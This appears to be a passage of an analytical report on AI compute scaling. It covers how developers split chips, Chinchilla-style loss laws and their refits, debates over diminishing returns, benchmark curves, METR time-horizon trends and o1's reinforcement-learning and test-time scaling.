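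Developers can move some chips between jobs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software Anthropic has built to assign its work to different kinds of chips across several cloud providers. With a system like this, a company could move chips from research to serve more customers during a busy period, then move them back later. The split between research and serving customers in one quarter is therefore a weak guide to the split in the next.

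Experiments can also take a larger share of R&D compute, leaving less for the final run. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New RL methods had given OpenAI a cheaper way to improve its models than a larger pretraining run. Scaling these methods up much further would have required more experiments and training tasks, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. So OpenAI applied them to a smaller model, which needed less compute for its final run.

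### Common mistakes

The simplest mistake is to treat every chip as a training chip. In the worked example, this makes the estimate of the training run four times too large. Using the 8-bit speed for a job that runs in 16-bit doubles the estimate again. This second mistake is easy to make because the H100e is defined by 8-bit speed, so anyone who converts a fleet into H100e already has the 8-bit figure. Together, the two mistakes give 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the 1.9 GW fleet, which is more than the example's result for 10 GW.

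Estimates of a developer's compute can also leave out chips that other companies use to serve its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products, on chips that OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably doesn't include. Epoch AI estimates that these chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them would lower the R&D share for 2025 from about 50% to about 40%. If the 1.9 GW already includes them, OpenAI controls only about 1.5 GW, and the training run in the example shrinks by a fifth. Anthropic's figures do include the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. Comparing the two companies' figures directly therefore makes OpenAI look more focused on research than it is.

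Running the new model will also take chips. A larger training run often produces a larger model, which needs more computation for each token it generates. If the developer plans to offer that model to all its users, it has to reserve enough of the new capacity to run it, which leaves less for training the next one. Epoch thinks serving costs may have been another reason OpenAI kept GPT-5 small.

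## Estimating how much extra compute lowers a model's error

In the worked example, the final training run grows from 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 5.3. Under the scaling law used below, which relates compute to loss, this growth lowers the reducible loss (the part that more compute can remove) by about a quarter, but the total loss by only about half a percent. Readers therefore need to know which loss a quoted improvement refers to.

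### Where the law came from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters (weights) and as many as 1.5 billion. The loss fell as a power law of each of model size, data and compute. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. They advised developers to put most extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much training data.

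Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The DeepMind team reached this result by training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They tested it by spending the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on a model a quarter of the size with over four times the data. The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run.

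Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much the training software adjusts the weights at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, so a model they measured partway through still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than a shorter run planned to end at that point would have reached. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists other causes found since, including how Kaplan's team counted parameters, and confirms Chinchilla's advice.

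The advice was sound, but one of the formulas behind it had the wrong constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from Epoch AI, recovered 245 of the training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They then dropped five outliers and refitted the formula. The DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded one exponent too much. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, in line with the 20 used for Chinchilla.

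### The formula, term by term

The law predicts a model's final pretraining loss *L* from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

With the refit's constants, this becomes:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

*E* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text.

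*A*/*N*^α is the cost of having a finite model. Doubling the number of parameters cuts this term by about 21%.

*B*/*D*^β is the cost of having finite data. Doubling the number of tokens cuts it by about 22%.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is about 0.082 and the third about 0.075. Adding *E* gives a loss of about 1.974. Even for this 2022 model, the reducible loss was only 8% of the total.

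Kaplan's formula for compute has no *E*, so its predicted loss would eventually reach zero, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve must flatten before then. Omitting *E* makes a large difference for big models. In the worked example, Kaplan's exponent gives an 8% fall in total loss, about 15 times the refit's figure. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested this directly on a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. A formula without an irreducible term, fitted to the smaller models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest.

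### Splitting a compute budget

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is therefore:

*C* = 6*ND*

For a fixed *C*, a larger model means fewer tokens. To find the best split, replace *D* with *C*/6*N* in the formula and set the derivative with respect to *N* to zero. The result is:

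α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more data. Solving for *N* and *D* gives:

- *N* = *G* × (*C*/6)^(β/(α+β))
- *D* = (1/*G*) × (*C*/6)^(α/(α+β))
- where *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β))

With the refit's constants, the exponents are 0.513 for *N* and 0.487 for *D*. Ten times the compute is therefore best used to train a model about 3.3 times as large on about 3.1 times as much data.

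Putting these values back into the formula makes both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 ÷ (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.178, with a minus sign because the loss falls.

Small mistakes in the split raise the loss only slightly, because the loss changes slowly near the best point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a shortcut that many developers use to find the split. For Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, the shortcut overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. This wasted 6.5% of the compute budget, which raises the reducible loss by only about 1%, given the refit's exponent.

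Many developers deliberately depart from the best split because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for lowering the loss with a fixed training budget. If the developer in the worked example made its 1.9 GW model a quarter of the ideal size and used four times the data, its reducible loss would be about 12% higher, the same as if it had used about half the compute with the ideal split. A developer that moves towards smaller models during a build-out therefore gives up some of the improvement in loss to make its models cheaper to run.

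### What the extra compute gives

The table starts from the run at 1.9 GW and assumes the best split each time.

| Training compute | Multiple | Reducible loss | Cut in reducible loss | Total loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 | 0.0387 | – | 1.856 |
| 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.3 | 0.0288 | 26% | 1.846 |
| 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9.5 | 0.0259 | 33% | 1.843 |
| 7.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 49 | 0.0193 | 50% | 1.837 |
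| 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1,000 | 0.0113 | 71% | 1.828 |

The second row shows the developer's 10 GW fleet with the same mix of chips, and the third shows the same fleet with new chips that do twice the work per watt. Doubling the efficiency of the new chips adds only seven percentage points to the cut in error.

The total loss falls only slightly, from 1.856 to 1.846, which raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from about 15.6% to 15.8%. But large differences between models can show up as small differences in loss. By the same formula, a run with GPT-4's compute would reach about 1.90, only about 0.055 above the 10 GW run. The formula does not show how much ability a model gains from each 0.01 drop in loss.

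Because the exponent is small, the estimate is also not very sensitive to errors in the compute figure. An error of a factor of two, which is easy to make, changes the estimated reducible loss by about 12%. If the developer used a tenth of its 10 GW fleet for the final run instead of the assumed quarter, it would have 2.1 times the original compute, and the reducible loss would fall by 12% instead of 26%.

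### What newer fits changed

Chinchilla was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Training compute depends on the parameters each token uses, so *N* in *C* = 6*ND* becomes the number of these active parameters. The model's total parameter count can be many times larger.

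*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fitted a law with separate terms for total size, data and sparsity, the share of parameters that a token skips. At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, up to the sparsest tested. But this holds only if all the models run their FLOPs at the same speed. Very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so the chips achieve a smaller share of their rated speed (lower utilisation). For a cluster of four servers running for five days, a less sparse design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one, because it could do more training in that time. The choice of model and the utilisation figure in the worked example therefore affect each other.

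If MoE models change only the constants in the scaling law and not the exponent, they have a lower loss than dense models at each budget, but 5.3 times the compute gives the same percentage gain for both. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that adding experts mainly changes the constants. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the efficiency advantage over dense models grows as a power law of compute, which suggests that the exponent changes too. The results may differ because, according to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), the benefit of experts shrinks as the model grows if the amount of data stays fixed, but grows with the amount of data if the model stays the same size. Using a very large number of experts also brings diminishing returns.

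Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, got a much smaller exponent from their own MoE models than either version of the Chinchilla formula gives:

| Law | Exponent | Cut from 5.3 times the compute | Cut from ten times | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original constants | 0.155 | 23% | 30% | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.178 | 26% | 34% | 49 times |
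| Bu and colleagues, own models | 0.091 | 14% | 19% | about 2,000 times |

The last row may be far less pessimistic than it looks. When a scaling law has a lower irreducible loss, more of the total loss is reducible, so a smaller exponent fits the same points. A small percentage cut in a large reducible loss can lower the total by as much as a large percentage cut in a small reducible loss.

Researchers have also questioned the shape of the formula. Because it adds the terms for model size and data, it assumes that neither affects how much the other helps. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this causes errors of several percent when the two are badly out of balance, as in a small model trained on a very large amount of data. They raised the sum of the two terms to an extra power, *k*:

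*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

This typically reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For the largest test runs, the prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one data set, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. The correction matters most for developers that train small models for a long time, so the earlier 12% penalty for a quarter-sized model is less certain than the figures for the best split.

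### How far the law stretches

The worked example applies the refit far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. DeepMind's experiments comparing models at fixed compute budgets went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 1.9 GW run is 500,000 times larger than that, and about 2,600 times larger than the run that produced Chinchilla.

Even short extrapolations can miss by more than the improvement in the worked example, where total loss falls by 0.5%. In one test, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted a power law to DeepMind's runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of the larger runs with an average error of 1.34%. Besiroglu and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.03 for *E*, which is nearly as large as the reducible loss of the 1.9 GW model. The third decimal place in the table is therefore useful for comparing rows, but not for predicting the loss a real model would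 reach.

Very different laws can fit the same runs almost equally well, which is a deeper problem than noisy data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Llama 3's. For each set, they fitted the formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach the same loss was 14 to 146 times higher under the most pessimistic fit than under the most optimistic one.

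Better software for fitting the laws would remove some of this spread, since the standard method often stopped short of the best fit. But some would remain, because on artificial data, two laws that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

Errors in the fit affect the predicted percentage cut in reducible loss less than they affect the predicted loss itself. If both of the refit's exponents are off by one standard error in the same direction, the cut from 5.3 times the compute is between 24% and 27%. That range covers only the error in the exponents and assumes the formula still holds at this scale. "About a quarter" is a reasonable planning figure, but a developer spending billions of dollars would fit a new formula to its own recent models.

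### The argument over "diminishing returns"

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in his *Scaling Paradox* essay, published by Forethought, that graphs of scaling laws hide very poor returns. Both axes of Kaplan's graphs are logarithmic, so a steady downward line can represent a tiny improvement for an enormous increase in resources. Each axis is also stretched to fill the frame, which makes the line look steep whatever its real slope. In Kaplan's compute graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times the compute.

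Ord measures accuracy as one divided by loss, and by that measure the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its compute requirements grew this fast. Ord adds that Chinchilla's results look even worse, because their curve flattens on logarithmic axes, while Kaplan's stays straight.

The curve flattens because of the irreducible loss, *E*. Subtracting *E* makes it a straight line again. Ord's measure of accuracy counts the unpredictable part of text as the model's error, so by the refit, even infinite compute would make the 1.9 GW model only 2% more "accurate". Measuring only the reducible loss avoids this, but Ord is still right that the curve is very shallow. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, and halving it twice takes about 2,400 times.

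*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues that if the price of a FLOP never fell, each further reduction in loss would cost many times more than the last. Based on the refit, for a developer to halve its reducible loss without spending more, the efficiency of its hardware and software would need to double between five and six times.

The returns from extra compute "have always diminished, right from the start", according to Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who added that developers had measured the effect and used it to plan their models. Gwern was commenting on the Econlib post *the importance of diminishing returns*, in which the economist Scott Sumner took a November 2024 Bloomberg report as a sign of diminishing returns. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, fell short of the company's hopes. The report mattered because it suggested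 results even worse than the power laws predicted. Gwern's short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* uses the phrase in this narrower sense, to mean returns that fall below the power laws' predictions.

Gwern's reply doesn't answer Ord's point about value for money, because an accurate forecast can still describe a bad investment. But the reply does change what counts as evidence that scaling has stopped working. If the developer in the example went from 1.9 to 10 GW and the total loss fell by half a percent, the result would match the law's prediction, even though a disappointed investor might say that scaling had failed.

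### Telling a shallow curve from a broken one

To tell the two apart, a developer needs to forecast the large model's loss before training it. The developer trains a series of smaller models with the same data and methods, fits a scaling law to their losses, and records the loss it predicts for the large model, with a margin of error. If the actual loss falls within that margin, returns have diminished as expected. If it is clearly higher, either something went wrong in the run or the law no longer holds at that scale.

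*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how to do the same check on a graph, by subtracting the irreducible loss from each model's loss and plotting the logarithm of what remains against the logarithm of compute. A power law gives a straight line. If the points for the largest models curve above that line, loss is falling more slowly than the law predicts.

An accurate result requires a good estimate of the irreducible loss. Suppose the true value is 1.817 but a researcher uses 1.787, one standard error lower. A model that follows the law exactly would then seem to cut its reducible loss by only 19% for ten times the compute, when the real cut is 34%. The line on the graph would flatten, and a normal run would look like a failure.

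A higher loss than expected doesn't show what caused it. Gwern lists several possible explanations for the 2024 reports. Training may have become unstable, or the model may have learned less than it should have from the same data. The developer may also have increased compute less than outsiders assumed. According to the refit, using ten times the predecessor's compute would cut the reducible loss by 34%, while using a hundred times would cut it by 56%. Or the loss may have been as expected while test scores or users' opinions stopped improving, which a graph of loss would not show.

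Developers can check a run before it ends. Bu and colleagues found that the loss curves of different-sized models have the same shape after rescaling, if the developer adjusts the training settings for each model's size. They used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model, with an error below 0.5% throughout. A developer could compare a run with its predicted curve, notice a problem early and stop before spending the rest of the budget.

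The speaker in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) keynote said "the scaling laws are holding". Microsoft sells AI and has reason to say so, so a forecast that outsiders can check is better evidence.

One such public test, in 2026, was inconclusive. Marin, an open project for training language models, fitted a law to four smaller models before its largest run. *Meta Models* (2026) compares that law with a second forecast, which also used data from the first 4% of the large run. Over the next 14 measurements, Marin's law was off by 0.058 on average, and the second forecast by 0.022. Both errors are larger than the fall in loss from 1.9 to 10 GW in the worked example. The run crashed before reaching 15% of its training, so the forecasts of its final loss remain untested.

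## Translating lower error into ability

In the worked example, going from 1.9 to 10 GW lowers the model's total loss by about 0.01, or half a percent. That can change the model's abilities a lot or hardly at all, because loss is an average over every token, and many tokens don't affect whether an answer is right.

If the improvement were spread equally across all tokens, the model would give each correct token about 1% more probability, for example 50.5% instead of 50%, and few users would notice. If the whole improvement fell on one token in a hundred, such as the digit that decides a calculation, the loss at those tokens would drop by about 1. That would multiply the probability of the right token by about 2.7, for example from 30% to 81%. The average loss would be the same in both cases.

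Developers can't predict from a scaling law for loss which case to expect. Researchers therefore often relate compute directly to test scores.

### Why scores rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again

The S-shaped curve of benchmark scores, described earlier, comes from the mix of easy and hard questions in a test. Scores climb fastest when many questions come within reach at about the same time, and slow down once only the hardest or faulty ones remain. Researchers usually describe the curve, plotted against the logarithm of compute, with a sigmoid function:

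score = *y*₀ + *L* ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*))

Here *y*₀ is the lowest score, often what a model would get by guessing, and *L* is the difference between that and the highest possible score. The constant *a* moves the curve left or right, and *b* sets how steep it is.

The table shows how 5.3 times the compute changes the score on a test scored from 0 to 100%, using an invented value of 2 for *b*.

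| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Cut in wrong answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18% | 13 | 14% |
| 50% | 81% | 31 | 62% |
| 95% | 98.8% | 3.8 | 76% |

The same extra compute adds 31 points in the middle of the curve and fewer than 4 near the top. Yet the last row has the largest proportional cut in wrong answers, so someone checking the model's work would find only a quarter as many mistakes.

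### What score a pretraining budget can reach

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what score a model can reach after post-training if its developer has a fixed budget for pretraining. Post-training covers RL and everything else developers do after pretraining.

The researchers used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards, mostly open-weight ones, which anyone can download. They also tested about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, so for each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a sigmoid that 98% of the models should score below, rather than an average. They treated this curve as the attainable score at each compute budget. The best score at each budget would have been a worse guide, because it could come from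 one unusual model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Less well at first |
| BBH | A mix of hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54% | No, scores kept rising |
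| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues filled in the last column by sorting the leaderboard models by date, fitting the curve to one period and checking it against the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the average miss was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The advantage was modest, partly because a high enough flat line will also sit above most models. The researchers also ran a harder check, using models they had tested themselves, some released a year after the leaderboard closed. The old curves still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks, though there were exceptions, mainly in mathematics.

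A forecast of mathematics scores from model size alone would have been useless. Between the start and end of the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the rise may reflect more compute, since a developer can train a model of the same size on more text. But post-training also improves some abilities far more than others. Models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, but well below it in mathematics and instruction-following.

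A developer can therefore forecast scores on knowledge tests from its pretraining budget with some confidence, but a forecast for mathematics is likely to go out of date. Even for knowledge, the worked example extrapolates a long way, because its smaller run uses 1,500 times the compute in the table. Zhang and colleagues found that a sigmoid also describes the GPQA scores of leading commercial models whose compute is known, but no fit can reliably locate the top of a curve until some models get near it.

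### Is the model levelling off, or the test?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) also draws an S-shaped curve for MMLU-Pro, but its forecast is more pessimistic. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Around 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the compute adds about 12 points. At 10²⁶ it adds about 3, and beyond 10²⁷ less than 1. Shukla summarizes this as 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase and concludes that scale alone gives vanishing returns. Both runs in the worked example are above 10²⁷ FLOP, so by this curve the 10 GW model would score less than one point higher than the 1.9 GW model.

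Much of the curve's shape comes from Shukla's assumptions. Only two models anchor it, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and two points can't determine a ceiling, a midpoint and a slope. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the DeepMind formula it comes from, 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is about 0.155. The larger exponent makes the remaining error shrink too quickly, so the curve flattens too soon.

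Even if we accept the curve as drawn, much of the levelling off comes from the test. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 3.6 times fewer points than the one before, but by the scaling law in the previous section, the corresponding drop in loss shrinks only by a factor of 1.5 each time. The remaining factor of 2.4 must come from the mistaken exponent and from the test, which has fewer and fewer points left to gain.

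The number of wrong answers can also fall proportionally faster than the reducible loss. On Shukla's curve, going from 90% to 95% correct takes 5.6 times the compute and halves the number of wrong answers, while a similar increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by only about a quarter.

The 95% ceiling is harder to interpret. If the answer key is wrong or ambiguous for the last 5% of questions, becoming more capable won't earn a model those points. If the questions are sound, the ceiling may be a real limit of the models. Researchers can check by examining the remaining mistakes. When the best models from several developers all give the same "wrong" answer, the key may be at fault.

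A test on which models still have room to improve gives a better idea of whether progress has stopped. In January 2026, the model with the longest measured time horizon, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Shukla had expected the next generation of models to be only marginally better. The increase in task length shows that this expectation was wrong, but not how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

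### How small gains add up over long tasks

A test made of short questions can miss improvements that matter in longer work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a task of many steps in which a single error means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*ᵗ. Setting this to 50% and solving for *t* gives the length of task the model finishes half the time:

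*t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

At 99% accuracy per step, the answer is 69 steps; at 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the tasks the model can finish. When *p* is close to 1, the formula is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length.

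However, the formula doesn't imply that task length grows in proportion to compute. Suppose the error rate per step falls as fast as the reducible loss. In the worked example, 5.3 times the compute would cut the error rate by 26%, from 1% to 0.74%, and task length would rise by about a third, from 69 steps to 93. Doubling it would take 49 times the compute. Nobody has shown that errors per step follow the loss this closely, and they may fall faster. But if the error rate falls slowly, compounding alone won't make task length grow quickly.

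Sinha and colleagues tested how long models stay accurate on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested two open model families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion).

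All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink as models grew. However, each family had at most four sizes, which was too few to fit a scaling law.

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula converts these results to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% per step, so the three models would look almost equal on a test of single steps.

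### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, whatever happened before, but Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate as it went on. It was nearly perfect on its first step, yet it failed half the time within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would have to get about one step in 20 wrong to fail that often.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the history had more errors, the models made more mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as it began, including its mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem.

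Real tasks can also tolerate more mistakes than the formula implies. A programmer who makes a mistake can run the program, see it fail and fix the fault, and an AI agent can do the same. For such work, noticing mistakes may matter more than avoiding them.

Errors also cluster by task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed around a third of these tasks on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. If every step carried the same small risk of error, the model would pass each task in roughly half of its attempts, and the chance of passing all six attempts would be about 1.6%, as would the chance of failing all six. On the tasks it always failed, GPT-5 probably lacked a particular skill or piece of knowledge, so a slightly lower error rate elsewhere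 would not have helped.

### The trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons measure ability on longer tasks without assuming anything about errors per step, and they have grown much faster than the formula and the scaling law together would suggest. METR (2026) published doubling times for the 50% horizon in January, and the table lists them beside the newer figure that Faisal reports.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
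|---|---:|---:|
| METR, whole record | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The newest figure follows an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had to add much longer tasks because models could do nearly all of its old ones, just as scores on MMLU-Pro had neared the maximum. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to Cotra, who works at METR. There were so few tasks the model couldn't do that METR could hardly tell a very strong model from an even stronger one. The choice of analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older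 models changed less.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast.

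But doubling the length of task a model can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore make the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 with a small improvement, but would need a much larger one for the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

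### How much of the trend belongs to compute

The evidence linking time horizons to compute is thin. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's two model families, described earlier, fit a power law but don't establish the link. Progress in 2025 provides some further evidence. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much larger training runs and far more RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers scaled up both, and the doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. But there was no very large jump, and GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

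OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the time horizon METR measures has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. If compute caused all of the horizon's growth, and training runs grew as fast as the fleet, then 5.3 times the compute in the worked example would make the horizon about ten times as long. On this rough, optimistic estimate, a developer whose model handles 40-hour tasks would get one that handles 400-hour tasks. The compounding formula gives only about 54 hours if errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss.

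The first figure is probably too high, because better methods and reasoning models also lengthened the horizon. The second is probably too low, because it leaves out RL and the ability to correct mistakes. The gap between them is much larger than any uncertainty about the number of chips.

Longer horizons on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work either. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures from ECI scores, not from METR's own tests, which adds some error, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

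METR's new tasks also showed that models are weak at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily check such work, so developers have had a harder time using RL to make models better at it.

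### What Altman measured and what he asserted

In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, meaning training compute, data and inference compute together. This would explain why scores rise slowly. He also claims that the socioeconomic value of intelligence grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises linearly, which would explain why developers keep spending anyway. He concludes that exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop soon.

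Some of this rests on measurements. Loss falls predictably with compute over many orders of magnitude, at least in the ranges researchers have tested. Anyone could also check Altman's figure that a token from GPT-4o in mid-2024 cost about 150 times less than one from GPT-4 in early 2023. But the measured law is a power law for loss, and turning it into a logarithmic law for intelligence takes an extra assumption. Benchmark scores don't justify that assumption, because they follow an S-shaped curve that is close to a straight line against log compute only in its middle part.

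The claim about value is an assertion that nobody can test by itself, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Only the combined claim about how value grows with resources can be right or wrong.

At a constant price for compute, an investor who spends ten times as much needs at least ten times the value, or each dollar earns less than before. Task length might meet that threshold if compute caused all of METR's trend. The time savings in Merali's experiment fall far short of it.

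## Adding reinforcement learning and thinking time

The scaling law for loss covers only pretraining. Compute also improves results during RL, when the model practises tasks, and after training, when it writes more reasoning or makes more attempts at each question. A developer pays for RL once per model but for thinking time with every answer.

### The o1 charts

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charted o1's accuracy on AIME, a US exam for top high-school math students, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used while answering. Both charts had logarithmic compute axes, and the points on each lay close to a straight line, so accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes,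 so outsiders could not tell how much compute the gains took.

More attempts also helped. On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Going from one attempt to 1,000 cut wrong answers from 26% to 7%, but took about a thousand times as much compute per problem.

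Extra attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the right one. A version of o1 with more programming training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it chose up to 50 programs to submit per problem from the many more it had written. A random choice would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. It didn't have to choose among its programs in that case because the contest's grading software checked them, but most real work has nothing like that software.

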